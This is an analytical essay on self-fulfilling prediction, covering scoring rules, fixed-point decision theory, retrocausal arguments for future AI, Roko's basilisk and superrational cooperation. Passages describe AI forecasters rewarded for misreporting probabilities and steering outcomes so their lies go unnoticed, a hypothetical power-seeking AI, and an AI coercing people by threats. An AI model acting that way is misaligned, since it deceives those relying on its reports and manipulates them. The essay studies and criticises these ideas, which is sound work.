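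According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics, including Henshel, consider continuous responses unrealistic and conclude that the result rarely applies. That conclusion seems too strong for a large crowd whose members react at different thresholds, since their combined response can be smooth even if each person's is abrupt. The objection is better when the outcome depends on one person.

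Suppose someone always does the opposite of what you predict. You announce the probability p that he will turn left at a junction, and he turns left if p is below 0.5 and right otherwise. The true probability of a left turn jumps from 1 to 0 when p reaches 0.5 and never equals p, so any forecast you announce is wrong.

If his response to your forecast were continuous, you could forecast correctly. Suppose his chance of turning left falls steadily from 1 to 0 as your forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Then 0.5 is correct, but you would be unlikely to find it by repeated revision. If you forecast 0.501, the true probability is 0.45. If you then revise your forecast to 0.45, the true probability becomes 1, and after that your forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

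Kakutani's theorem covers the case in which he is willing to randomise. Suppose that a forecast of 0.5 leaves him indifferent, so that he would turn either way or toss a coin with any bias. Then f(0.5) is the whole range from 0 to 1, and a fixed point is a forecast p that lies in the range f(p). Kakutani proved that a fixed point must exist if no range has gaps and the ranges join up without breaks, and here it is 0.5. But your forecast comes true only if he picks the fair coin, and he has no reason to, because he is indifferent between all the coins.

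You could also randomise your forecast. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who does this can stay calibrated however abruptly people respond, meaning that the forecasts match the outcomes on average, according to a chosen set of tests. Suppose you toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. The contrarian turns left whenever you say 0.49 and right whenever you say 0.51, so he turns left half the time, and your average forecast is also 0.5. Each forecast is badly wrong on its own, but one algorithm that Perdomo uses as an illustration only has to pass tests that vary continuously with the forecast, and a sufficiently smooth test barely distinguishes 0.49 from 0.51.

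Another remedy is to forecast what will happen under each possible response to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes an epidemic in which a wave comes unless people distance, and officials order distancing only if the forecast probability of a wave is above 50 percent. No single probability can be right. But it is correct to forecast a wave without distancing and no wave with it, whatever the officials do. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through their response, and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. It doesn't help with the contrarian, because his response to your forecast is the decision you were trying to predict.

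### Fixed-point decision theory

If several beliefs would each make themselves true, someone who knows this has to decide which to adopt. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, describes an answer called FixDT, short for "fixed-point decision theory". He credits the name to Scott Garrabrant.

An agent that follows FixDT starts with a function f, which takes each set of probabilities the agent could hold and returns the probabilities it thinks events would have if it held them. (If it thought its beliefs had no influence on the world, f would return the same probabilities every time.) The agent may only adopt a fixed point of f, since any other probabilities would be wrong, according to f, if the agent held them. Among the fixed points, it adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

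An editor who followed FixDT and wished the depositors well would compare 0, 1/2 and 1, and publish 0. She could not publish 0.1. That forecast would also keep the bank fairly safe, but the true probability would then be 0.028, so the forecast would be false.

In some cases the first rule excludes nothing. The philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a man about to leap across a chasm, whose chance of success always equals his confidence that he will succeed. Every degree of confidence is a fixed point. If he wants to reach the other side, FixDT recommends being certain that he will.

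Demski also tries to treat actions as self-fulfilling beliefs. If a robot's motor switches on whenever the robot is confident enough that it will, the robot can start the motor by adopting that belief, and it needs no separate list of possible actions. He leaves open whether f should describe what a belief causes or something looser, such as how often an event happens when the agent gives it a certain probability. A two-boxer and a one-boxer could therefore both follow FixDT in Newcomb's problem by using different functions for f.

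Demski worries mainly that the agent may be unable to learn f. It observes events rather than probabilities, and only the events that follow from the belief it actually holds. Suppose an agent in the editor's position gives equal weight to two hypotheses about the bank. One is the true function, p²(3 − 2p). The other is (p + 1)/2, which puts the probability of failure halfway between the forecast and 1 and makes 1 the only correct forecast. The average of the two functions also has just one fixed point, at 1, so the agent forecasts failure and the bank fails. Both hypotheses implied that the bank would fail given that forecast, so the agent still gives them equal weight and never finds out that it could have forecast 0 and been right.

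Stable fixed points may be easier to learn. If a belief is close to one, the true probability is closer still, so hypotheses that pull the belief towards that point tend to do well. Near an unstable fixed point, the true probability is further away than the belief, so hypotheses that pull the belief towards the point lose credit. An agent might therefore learn only the stable fixed points, which would be a serious limitation if those lead to terrible outcomes and the unstable ones to wonderful outcomes, as may be the case.

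One repair could be to bias beliefs towards good outcomes. Demski imagines a news network that notices about 5 percent more bank runs each week than it forecasts. As its reporters honestly raise their forecasts, there are more runs. The network could tell them to cut each forecast by 10 percent, but the published numbers would no longer be honest probabilities, and viewers who noticed could add the 10 percent back. Demski offers this as grounds for pessimism, not as proof that FixDT must fail. He leaves combining the theory with policy-level reasoning to future work.

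### Paying for accuracy

The usual way to pay a forecaster for accuracy is with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster who cannot influence the event does best on average by reporting what he believes. One such rule charges a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who thinks the probability is 0.3 minimises his expected penalty by reporting 0.3.

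Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld, in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, show that this can fail when the report influences the event. (They were thinking of AI systems built only to answer questions.) Take the function from the club meeting, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, and let it now give the probability of a strike after a forecast of p. The only correct forecast is 0.4, but it does not earn the lowest penalty:

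| Report | True probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The expected penalty is 0.2 + 0.1p, so the forecaster minimizes it by announcing that there will certainly be no strike, while believing that there is a 20 percent chance of one. This report is less accurate than 0.4, but it makes a strike less likely, and an event with a 20 percent chance is easier to predict than one with a 40 percent chance. Under the logarithmic rule, which gives an infinite penalty for ruling out something that then happens, the best report is about 0.18, and the true probability is then about 0.29.

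Other proper scoring rules have the same defect. For every strictly proper rule (one under which honesty is the only best policy when reports have no influence), there is some function f that has a single fixed point but rewards the forecaster more for reporting something else. If you pick f at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it is 0 or 1. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier found an incentive to manipulate events in a two-outcome model, and added audits to the model while looking for rules that would remove the incentive.

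In the follow-up paper, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with two outcomes, a rule can keep the report as close to the true probability as you like, if you know a limit on how steep f is. But the stakes would have to vary absurdly, for instance from millions of dollars near a probability of 2/3 to a few cents near 1/2. With three outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. They also generated 1,000 random linear functions with five outcomes, and their program found the best report for 948 of them within the time limit. The average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10, on a scale where certainty in one outcome is about 1.41 away from certainty in another. These were toy functions, so we can infer little from this average about how wrong a real forecaster would be.

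When there are several fixed points, rewarding accuracy does not favour the good ones. In the bank example, the expected penalty is 4p²(1 − p)², which is zero at both 0 and 1, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer a safe bank to a ruined one. The penalty is highest at 1/2, even though a forecast of 1/2 is exactly correct. Perdomo proves a more general version of this result, in which predictions pass every test of calibration and still have the largest possible expected error.

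Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail for conditional forecasts too, even when a correct one exists. Suppose the chance of a wave is 90 percent without distancing and 50 percent with it, and officials choose whichever option has the lower forecast. If the forecaster is honest, they order distancing, and his expected penalty is 0.25. If he falsely says that distancing makes a wave certain, they do nothing, and his expected penalty is 0.09. Because nobody tries distancing, nobody discovers the lie. Boeken and colleagues describe special cases in which this can be prevented, for example by rewarding the forecaster partly according to how well things turn out for the decision maker.

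A forecaster who does not try to exploit his influence can reach a fixed point. In one procedure that Oesterheld and colleagues discuss, he treats the current probability of the event as given, chooses the best report for it, lets the world respond, and repeats. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, each round replaces p with f(p), as the editor did with her drafts. He can settle only where the report matches the response, and where he ends up depends on whether he started from 0.4 or 0.6. Treutlein and Hudson apply a similar idea to training AI systems in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*.

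### Prophecies that loop

None of these forecasters can see the future. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Rennick (2021) asks what would happen if someone could, and when the result would be a causal loop. In a causal loop, each event helps to cause the next, and the last helps to cause the first.

In one of her examples, from a television cartoon, a fortune teller tells an old man that he will be wearing red shoes when he meets his true love, so he wears red shoes every day. If the fortune teller made this up, there is no loop, because the prophecy led him to wear the shoes but was not caused by his wearing them. In Garth Nix's Old Kingdom novels, a group of seers called the Clayr have visions of themselves admitting new members, and later admit those people because of the visions. The future admissions also cause the visions, so the causes run in a circle.

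A prediction can be accurate and help to make itself true without forming a causal loop. The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined finding a library book that described his whole life, including the moment when reading it reminded him of an appointment and he left. If the book's author had witnessed these events and carried the news back in time, there would be a loop. A note in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* adds that there would be no loop if a supercomputer had worked the events out from deterministic laws and the state of the world. The usual predictor in Newcomb's problem is more like the supercomputer. In an ordinary plan, too, the cause is a present belief about the future, although some writers describe purposeful action as a kind of time travel.

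Rennick also describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor actually sees the future. Billy has always intended to take both boxes. The predictor tells him that he will take only one because she has seen him do it, and he takes one because he thinks he now knows he will.

One objection to such loops is that each step in Billy's story has a cause, but nothing seems to explain the loop as a whole. Rennick answers, following earlier writers on time travel, that ordinary history has the same gap. We can't say where the atoms in a table ultimately came from either, and we expect more of a loop only because we can see all of it at once. This is a reasonable defence of the possibility of loops, but it doesn't explain why Billy heard one announcement and not the other. Consistency doesn't explain this either, because both announcements are fixed points. If the predictor had said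 "two boxes", Billy would have taken two, as he had always meant to.

Rennick thinks that whether a loop needs the wild coincidences that worried Price and Horwich depends on whether the people in it cooperate. The Clayr act on their visions willingly, so it is not surprising that the visions come true. Oedipus tries to escape a prophecy that he will kill his father and marry his mother, and his attempts bring it about, which may take a good deal of bad luck. She concludes that loops with willing participants would probably be more common. A person who complies with every announcement makes them all correct, but if someone defies every announcement, like the contrarian at the junction, a prophecy about him can come true only if some accident stops him, as with Ismael's rockets.

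### Which fixed point?

Requiring consistency sometimes leaves only one possible prediction. If the absolute value of f's slope never exceeds some constant below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point, and repeated revision converges to it from any starting belief. The strike example meets this condition because its slope is always 0.5. There can be several fixed points when beliefs influence events more strongly, or when two agents predict each other.

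Something else then has to select one. In the bank example, it could be the editor's first draft, her wish to protect the depositors, or an oracle whom everyone obeys. It could even be a signal that has no bearing on the economy but affects the outcome because people expect it to. Economists studied such cases in the 1980s and called them sunspot equilibria.

Someone who argues that people should bring about a self-consistent outcome therefore needs a reason to prefer it to the other self-consistent outcomes, and that reason may depend on who is choosing. Under FixDT, an editor who cares about the depositors should publish 0. If she had bet her savings on the bank's collapse and cared only about the money, she should publish 1.

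## Arguments that a future agent acts on the present

An editor or an oracle can determine which of several self-consistent outcomes comes about. Some writers make the stranger proposal that the outcome itself can do this. On this view, a machine intelligence that does not yet exist is already getting people to build it. Most of these writers don't believe in time machines, but they think the future counts as a cause simply because agents act on what they foresee.

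### Agency as time travel

In *Saving Time* (2021), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scott Garrabrant writes that "agency is time travel". An agent models the consequences of its possible actions and picks an action because of them. In that sense the consequence causes the action, even though the action comes first.

But the action also causes the consequence, so the causes seem to run in a circle. AXRP's podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) gives the example of a chess game, where I choose my move by guessing your next move, which in turn depends on the move I choose.

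Garrabrant removes the circularity by distinguishing a rough model of the consequences from the actual consequences. The model comes before the choice, and the choice comes before the actual consequences. In Newcomb's problem, a rough model of your action comes before the predictor fills the boxes. By his own account, then, a model of the action comes before the action itself, so his slogan is less precise than his solution.

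Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, formally defines "before" in a way that might make this precise. He describes a situation as a set of independent factors, like separate rolls of dice, that together determine everything that happens. The history of a fact is the smallest set of factors you need to know to work it out. One fact is before another if its history is contained in the other's.

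Suppose a farmer has to decide on Friday whether to bring in her hay, and that only three factors matter:

| | History |
|---|---|
| What she expects the weather to do | barometer |
| Whether she brings in the hay | barometer, tiredness |
| The complete state of the farm on Saturday | barometer, tiredness, overnight wind |

Each history contains the one above it, so her expectation is before her decision, and her decision is before the outcome. The outcome is not before the decision, because its history includes the wind, which is not in the decision's history. Two facts cannot each be strictly before the other, because two sets cannot strictly contain each other.

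The framework therefore supports the idea that a rough description of an event can come earlier in the ordering than a detailed one, but not the stronger idea that the actual future causes present choices. Garrabrant calls this part of his paper speculative and expects some of its ideas to be dead ends. He also admits in the essay that we do not know how an agent could learn an ordering that differs from the order of physical events.

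The paper also defines observing a fact as being able to safely assume that it holds. An agent can do this when its choice makes no difference to whether the fact holds and, if the fact does not hold, makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. Someone who sees a million dollars in a transparent Newcomb's box has not observed it in this sense, because whether the money is there depends on what she would choose. By the same test, nobody can observe a future that depends on their own choices, however clearly they think they foresee it.

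### Land's invasion from the future

The British philosopher Nick Land gave the idea its most extreme form. According to The New World, a British newspaper, his 1993 essay "Machinic Desire" describes what we take for the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence. In Land's account, the AI has no materials of its own, so it has to assemble itself out of human institutions, with the unwitting help of people doing business.

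*Pensare sull'orlo del collasso*, an Italian article on Land, identifies two claims in his theory of time, that the future is as real as the past and that it can interfere with the present. Many philosophers of time accept the first claim, but the second does not follow from it. Next week's weather may be as real as last week's without affecting today's.

Land and his colleagues in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group formed at the University of Warwick, used the word "hyperstition" for ideas that make themselves real, as when engineers build a device they first came across in science fiction. A hyperstition is a kind of self-fulfilling prediction that requires only readers who like the idea enough to work on it.

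In another essay, "Meltdown", which the wiki Libarynth reproduces, Land announces that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". He also lists the years at which history passes into a faster phase: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps between them are 256 years, 128, 64 and so on down to 1, so each year is halfway between the previous one and 2012. The list comes from repeating

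f(x) = (x + 2012)/2,

which has a stable fixed point at 2012. That year passed without a meltdown. It may be unfair to treat the list as a forecast, since Land mixed philosophy with fiction. But it is easy to write down a process that converges on a date, and much harder to show that history follows the process.

Some of Land's later writing does not depend on time travel. *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* argues that capital transforms itself more thoroughly than any revolution from outside could. This is a claim about feedback, in which profits pay for machines that produce more profits. Spike Art Magazine suggests that we can take Land's ideas seriously without literally believing in an evil agent from the future.

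### Pythia

In a more recent version of the argument, the future intelligence is called Pythia, after the priestess who spoke for the oracle at Delphi. This version relies on prediction instead of literal time travel. If you expect to regret eating a second packet of crisps, you might put the packet out of reach. In a manner of speaking, your future regret has then affected what you do now.

The rest of the argument is about power. Money, knowledge and computing resources are useful for almost any goal, so capable agents have reason to seek them. Agents that put less effort into this grow more slowly and lose influence. Eventually competition leaves only agents that care about nothing except their own growth. Even a single system that ruled the world might not escape this, because its parts could compete. Pythia is the end of this process, an extremely intelligent system that values only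 its own growth.

Two firms that start at the same size can illustrate the part about competition. One reinvests everything and grows at 10 percent a year, and the other spends a little on things it values and grows at 8 percent. After 100 years the second firm has about 14 percent of their combined wealth, and after 300 years it has 0.4 percent. But after the first century it has also grown to about 2,200 times its original size. It loses influence but disappears only if the two firms compete for something in limited supply or the larger one takes what the smaller one has, so the argument needs to assume one of these.

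Some of the argument's supporters do not think Pythia is inevitable. A powerful system might remain in some other state for a very long time by restoring itself from an earlier copy or by repeatedly checking whether its values had drifted. They conclude that a safe AI system would need values that remain stable under this kind of pressure, in addition to behaving well in tests.

### Neo-fatalism

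Some writers call the attitude behind these arguments "neo-fatalism". The neo-fatalist's fate emerges from the behaviour of a system, rather than being written in advance as in the old stories. It could have been different, but after a certain point it is very hard to change.

The standard illustration is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. The share of red balls approaches a limit, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After 1,000 draws, the limit will probably be within about three percentage points of the current share.

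This kind of fate differs from a stable fixed point because the urn does not tend to return to any particular share of red balls. If the share is p, the chance of drawing red is also p, and the expected share after the next draw is still p, so every share is a fixed point on average. Suppose the urn holds 501 balls of each colour and someone adds 1,000 blue ones. The share of red drops from 50 percent to 25 percent and will probably stay close to that. Chance in the early draws decides where the urn settles, but a large enough intervention can change it later.

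The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster conjectured in 1976 that the more rigidly people's behaviour depends on one another's, the more strongly they feel that the system they are in has a will of its own. People in a square who are only trying to avoid collisions can walk more or less where they like. But in a dance where each person's steps depend on those of the people in front, the dancers may end up somewhere that nobody chose. Something might seem to be steering them, though they are only reacting to each other. This may be a better explanation of why capitalism can feel like an invasion.

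Neo-fatalists also see prophecy as a tool. When enough people believe that a technological revolution is coming, students learn the skills it will need, entrepreneurs start companies and governments build infrastructure. Each group assumes the revolution will happen, and together they bring it about. Someone who wants a particular future can therefore promote it by presenting it as a neutral forecast. A doctor can believe that a patient will relapse and still try to prevent it, so one neo-fatalist slogan, that to believe in a future is to consent to it, goes too far.

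### The shared argument

Land, the Pythia argument and neo-fatalism differ in how literally they mean it, but the reasoning they have in common runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents choose what to do by predicting the consequences.
2. When an agent acts on a prediction, the predicted future influences the action.
3. More capable agents predict more accurately, so the actual future has more influence on what they do.
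4. Capable agents foresee a future dominated by power-seeking machines, and prepare for it by building such machines or competing with them.
5. These preparations help to bring that future about.
6. So the machines of the future bring themselves into existence by acting on the present.

Premise 2 is ambiguous because "the predicted future" can mean either what someone now expects or what will actually happen. The premise is plausible only in the first sense, but the conclusion depends on the second.

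A critic of the Pythia argument illustrated this with a thermostat. Suppose it is set to 20°C and the room is at 15°C. The room will reach 20°C in an hour if the window is closed, but will never get above 17°C if the window is open in midwinter. The thermostat turns on the heating in both cases because the room is now too cold. Opening the window works like a bilking test, since it prevents the later event without changing the earlier one. If the temperature in an hour's time were causing the heating to come on, opening the window should have affected whether it came on.

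The objection also applies to agents that, unlike a thermostat, make predictions. If you don't know about the open window, you will turn up the heating and expect a warm room. The explanation for what you did is your expectation rather than a future warm room, since the room never gets warm.

A better predictor would have noticed the window, but she would have done so by feeling a draught in the present. Likewise, a harbourmaster who trusts a tide table moves her boats before high water, and she is nearly always right. Her action matches the later tide because both depend on the motions of the moon and the earth, which astronomers had already worked out. If somebody secretly closed a barrier across the river mouth, she would still move the boats. More accurate predictions make actions match later events more closely, but they do not reverse the direction of causation.

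### The view from inside

Defenders of the argument have a better reply. They say that this description comes from an outsider who can see the window. An agent inside the situation has access to the future only through its own predictions, which must account for what it will do because of them. It can therefore settle only on a future that its own prediction would not prevent, and this condition has the same form as p = f(p).

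Suppose someone throws a ball at your face. If you predict that it will hit you, you raise your hand and it doesn't hit you, so you can't keep that prediction. If you predict that you will catch it, you raise your hand and catch it, so you can. You might also predict that you will leap up and kick the ball away, but if you don't have the skill, you will abandon that prediction when you try. On this view, to do something deliberately is to hold on to a prediction that your actions can make true.

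This seems to describe some of our quick decisions fairly well, but it does not give the future any causal power. "I will catch it" and "I will duck" can both be self-consistent predictions, and the choice between them depends on your preferences and abilities, which exist now. You could also avoid the circularity by comparing what would happen if you raised your hand with what would happen if you ducked, and then choosing. A prediction that is consistent with everything you know can still be wrong, for example if the ball is much heavier than it looked.

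The same points apply to premise 4. If investors expect machines to dominate the economy and build them for that reason, their expectation may be self-consistent. But an expectation that governments will restrict the machines could also be self-consistent, if it led investors to put their money elsewhere. So premise 4 needs a reason why people will expect the first future rather than the second.

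### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a user of the web forum LessWrong called Roko described a future agent that influences the present with a threat. In the usual version, a powerful and otherwise benevolent AI wants to have been created as early as possible, so it punishes people who knew that it might exist and did not help to build it. People who foresee this are supposed to help in order to avoid the punishment. Viewpoint Magazine's *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* (2017) calls the idea the most dangerous meme ever created, and Zoda (2021), a thesis on the far-right movement neoreaction, treats it as a hyperstition.

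The threat has force only if people respond to it. Suppose that help from everyone who hears the argument would be worth 100 units to the AI, and that punishing all of them would cost it 10. Let r be the share of people who would help if they expected it to punish those who refuse, and suppose for now that they can predict what it will do. Nobody helps an AI that they know will not punish. Such an AI gets 0, and one that punishes gets

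100r − 10(1 − r) = 110r − 10.

This is above 0 only if r is more than 1/11, or about 9 percent. Below that, the threat is not worth making, so people who work this out have no reason to prepare to give in, and r falls towards 0. Above it, the AI should punish, so people who fear the punishment more than they mind helping have a reason to give in, and r rises towards 1. The two stable fixed points are r = 1, where everyone helps and the AI never has to punish anybody, and r = 0, where nobody would help and the AI makes no threat.

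The most common objection is that the AI would have no reason to carry out the threat. By the time it exists, people have either helped or not, and punishing them would use resources without changing what they did. An AI that followed causal decision theory would therefore not punish them.

The best reply is that the AI might choose a general policy instead of judging each act separately, like the passenger in the desert who pays the driver once he is safely in town. But the passenger's policy of paying benefits him only because the driver can tell whether he will pay. In the basilisk story, people living now would have to predict the behavior of an AI that does not exist yet and is supposed to be far more intelligent than they are.

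People would not have to predict the AI very accurately for punishing to be its better choice. Suppose everyone would help if they expected punishment, and let a be the probability that a person guesses correctly what the AI will do. An AI that punishes gets help from a share a of people, for a payoff of 110a − 10. One that does not punish gets help from those who wrongly expect it to, for a payoff of 100(1 − a). Punishing is better if a is above 110/210, or about 52 percent.

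If the guesses are no better than a coin toss, however, punishing yields 45 and not punishing yields 50. It is hard to see how people could guess better. They imagine the AI from their own fears and the stories they have read, which would be the same whatever the AI eventually did. As with the open window, what people imagine now produces the effect, and the actual AI adds nothing. Working out what a rational AI would do may not help either, because both fixed points are consistent with everyone being rational.

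Another objection is that many possible AIs have incompatible demands. The basilisk might punish people who failed to help it, and a rival might punish people who did. Suppose either punishment is as bad as losing 1,000,000 units, helping loses you 10, and you give the basilisk a one in 10,000 chance. If you consider only the basilisk, the expected loss is 100 from refusing and 10 from helping, so you should help. But if you think the rival is 95 percent as likely as the basilisk, helping adds an expected loss of 95 to the original 10, for a total of 105, so you should refuse.

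A defender can reply that the basilisk is more likely than an AI that punishes people for building AIs, because people who give in to the basilisk will build it, and hardly anyone would want to build the other. This point about motives is reasonable, but it makes the basilisk more likely only if a fair number of people give in, which is what the argument was supposed to persuade them to do. People who dislike threats could just as well build an AI that never makes threats.

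The objection that best fits the structure of the problem is that people should adopt a policy of not responding to such threats. If they reliably ignored them, r would be 0 and the AI would gain nothing by making them. Ignoring the threat is then a self-consistent outcome, and nearly everyone would prefer it to the one in which people respond. The bad outcome comes about most easily when the people in it cooperate, as with the looped prophecies in fiction.

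This policy has limits. One person who adopts it hardly changes r, so if enough other people give in, the AI might still find the threat worth making and punish him along with everyone else who refuses. It also offers no protection against an AI that punishes people out of spite, since such an AI does not care whether anyone responds. But in that case helping to build it would be a very odd precaution. The policy also has to distinguish threats from ordinary consequences, because a landlord who evicts people for not paying rent is not a basilisk. One test is whether the agent would still want to do the harmful thing if it could not influence anybody's choice. The landlord would, because he can let the flat to someone else, and the basilisk would not. (Whether agents that do not yet exist could strike a fair bargain with living people, instead of threatening them, is a question about value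 handshakes.)

### "Retrocausal" as shorthand

If "retrocausal" is shorthand for prediction, Land's invasion from the future is the claim that people build intelligent machines because they expect them to be powerful and profitable. This may well be true, but expectations can change. Funding for artificial intelligence fell sharply in the 1970s, and again in the late 1980s, when researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. Investors acting on their own forecasts would easily explain both declines, but it is not clear why a future intelligence arranging its own creation would have allowed them.

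The claim that competition favours power-seeking systems also remains tenable, because it does not require the future to act on the present. It depends on how fast such systems grow, what they compete for, and whether anyone can restrain them, so someone can take the danger very seriously and still reject all talk of time travel. The suggestion that the future makes present choices is not tenable. An investor who says that the machines were coming anyway is stating his own forecast, and he is responsible for how he acts on it.

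Prediction does not explain every case, because two agents who run the same reasoning will make matching choices even if one lives a thousand years after the other. But this acausal dependence would be the same if they lived at the same time, so the later agent is not acting backward in time on the earlier one.

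## Cooperation between agents who predict each other

Some writers think that agents who reason in the same way have a reason to cooperate when they would otherwise betray each other. The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher designed at the RAND Corporation in 1950.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* includes a version without prisoners. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red one but likes blue better. Each would be happiest with both caps and unhappiest with none. Each has to decide whether to give their cap to the other ("cooperate") or keep it ("defect"), and we can suppose that neither sees the other's choice before making their own. With the payoffs that *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calls traditional, Bill gets:

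| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Bill defects | 5 | 1 |

Bill does better by defecting whatever Rose does. He gets 5 rather than 3 if she cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if she defects. Rose is in the same position, so both keep their caps and get 1, although they could have swapped and got 3. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. In a long series of games they could reward or punish each other's earlier moves, which would make cooperation easier to explain, but they play only once.

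### A copy and twenty friends

Suppose you play this game against an exact copy of yourself. The copy will do whatever you do, so you will get 3 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect. You cannot get 5 or 0, because those payoffs require the two of you to act differently.

In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter extended this reasoning from copies to rational people in general. He argued that if there is one rational choice, rational people in the same situation will all find it, so each can choose assuming that the others will make the same choice. He called this superrationality. Anatol Rapoport had made a similar argument in the 1960s.

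In 1983 Hofstadter tried the idea on 20 friends. Each sent him a single letter, C or D, which he would play against each of the other 19 letters for the payoffs above, in dollars. Everyone would get $57 if they all cooperated and $19 if they all defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, and the six who cooperated got $15 each.

Hofstadter denied that the argument involved any strange kind of causation. He wrote that schoolchildren figure out what 507 divided by 13 is rather than choose it, and that his friends were supposed to figure out the answer to his letter in the same way.

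### Binmore's objection

In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), the economist Ken Binmore recalls that when he misbehaved, his mother would ask what would happen if everybody behaved like that. He thinks people who argue for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma make the same mistake. The superrational argument is a comparison of only two of the payoff table's four cells, the ones in which both players act alike.

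Binmore can agree that two rational players will end up in one of those two cells. But they may conclude this only once they know what is rational, and it does not remove any of their options beforehand. To find out what is rational, Bill has to consider what he would get if he acted differently from Rose. He then finds that defecting is better whatever she does. Rose finds the same, so they act alike by both defecting.

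Hofstadter's comparison with arithmetic is open to this objection too. A child who would like the answer to be 40 still has to write 39. Similarly, if there is a single rational choice, it would be better for everyone if that choice were cooperation, but this does not show that it is, since everyone would also be choosing alike if they all defected.

The evidential theorist has a better argument because she doesn't need to ignore any cells. She weights each one by its probability given her own choice. If she is playing an exact copy, the cells where the players choose differently have zero probability because of how the copy came about, whatever the right theory of rationality may be. Those cells get some weight if the other player is less similar to her.

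A causal theorist replies that your choice doesn't cause the copy's, so by cooperating you always give up 1 or 2 units. The same dispute arises over Newcomb's problem. David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between similar people is two Newcomb's problems, one for each player. Fourny (2017) points out that two-boxing agrees with the assumption behind Nash equilibrium that your choice is independent of what the other party has done.

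### How similar is similar enough?

Let q be the probability that the other player does the same as you, and suppose it is the same whether you cooperate or defect. For an evidential theorist:

- Cooperating is worth 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q.
- Defecting is worth 1q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Cooperating is better if 3q > 5 − 4q, which means q must be above 5/7, or about 71 percent. If each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect beforehand, this threshold is a correlation of 2q − 1 = 3/7, or about 0.43.

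To get a general formula, let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. Cooperation is then better if

q > (T − S) / (T − S + R − P).

Newcomb's problem fits the same formula, with T = $1,001,000, R = $1,000,000, P = $1,000 and S = $0, which gives a required predictor accuracy of 0.5005. The cap game requires a much closer match because its gain from mutual cooperation is small compared with the gap between its best and worst outcomes.

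A single value of q can also be misleading. Suppose cooperation is rare, and Rose has a 20 percent chance of cooperating if Bill cooperates and a 5 percent chance if he defects. Bill's expected payoff is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 if he cooperates and 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 if he defects. He should defect, even though Rose is four times as likely to cooperate if he does. An evidential theorist cares how many percentage points her own cooperation adds to the chance that the other player cooperates.

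The more players there are, the less similar to you each one has to be for cooperation to be worthwhile. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a simplified version of Hofstadter's game in which cooperating gives each of the 19 others $2 and defecting gives you $5. If your cooperation makes each of the others more likely to cooperate by d, you can expect an extra 19 × $2 × d = $38d, which is more than $5 if d is above about 13 percent. With 2,000 players, the threshold falls to about 0.13 percent, which is why Oesterheld thinks the idea matters most in a universe with a vast number of civilisations.

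The players have to be similar in the reasoning that leads to their choice. In Oesterheld's view, it makes little difference if a near-copy has forgotten a childhood memory, or has read the instructions in Arial instead of Times New Roman. But if the 19 other players all make fun of superrationality, your cooperating for superrational reasons is no evidence of what they will do. A player called Dennis also can't decide that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". He would make the exception because he wants more money, and if the others reason as he does, they will make exceptions for themselves.

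Learning what the other players will probably do can also weaken the connection between your choice and theirs. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads your postcard and tells you that 18 of the 19 other players are going to defect. His predictions are almost always right, so your own choice now gives you hardly any further evidence about theirs, and an evidential theorist changes her answer from C to D. She would do the same if he had told her that everyone else was cooperating. But he makes such announcements to all the players, and that may be why so many of them defect. If they were similar enough and reasoned at the policy level, they would all decide in advance to cooperate whatever he told them, and he would then predict cooperation.

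### Programs that read each other

Bill and Rose can only estimate how alike they are. Computer programs could do better if each received the other's source code, the text that determines what a program does. Suppose Bill and Rose each submit a program to play for them, and both programs follow the rule "cooperate if the other does".

If Bill's program does x and Rose's does y, the rule replaces (x, y) with (y, x). The rule has two fixed points, one where both programs cooperate and one where both defect, and it gives no reason to prefer either. If one program starts by cooperating and the other by defecting, they swap actions forever. If Bill's program copied Rose's while Rose's did the opposite of his, there would be no fixed point.

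Programs that follow the rule by simulating each other never reach an answer. Bill's program begins by running Rose's, which begins by running Bill's, and so on.

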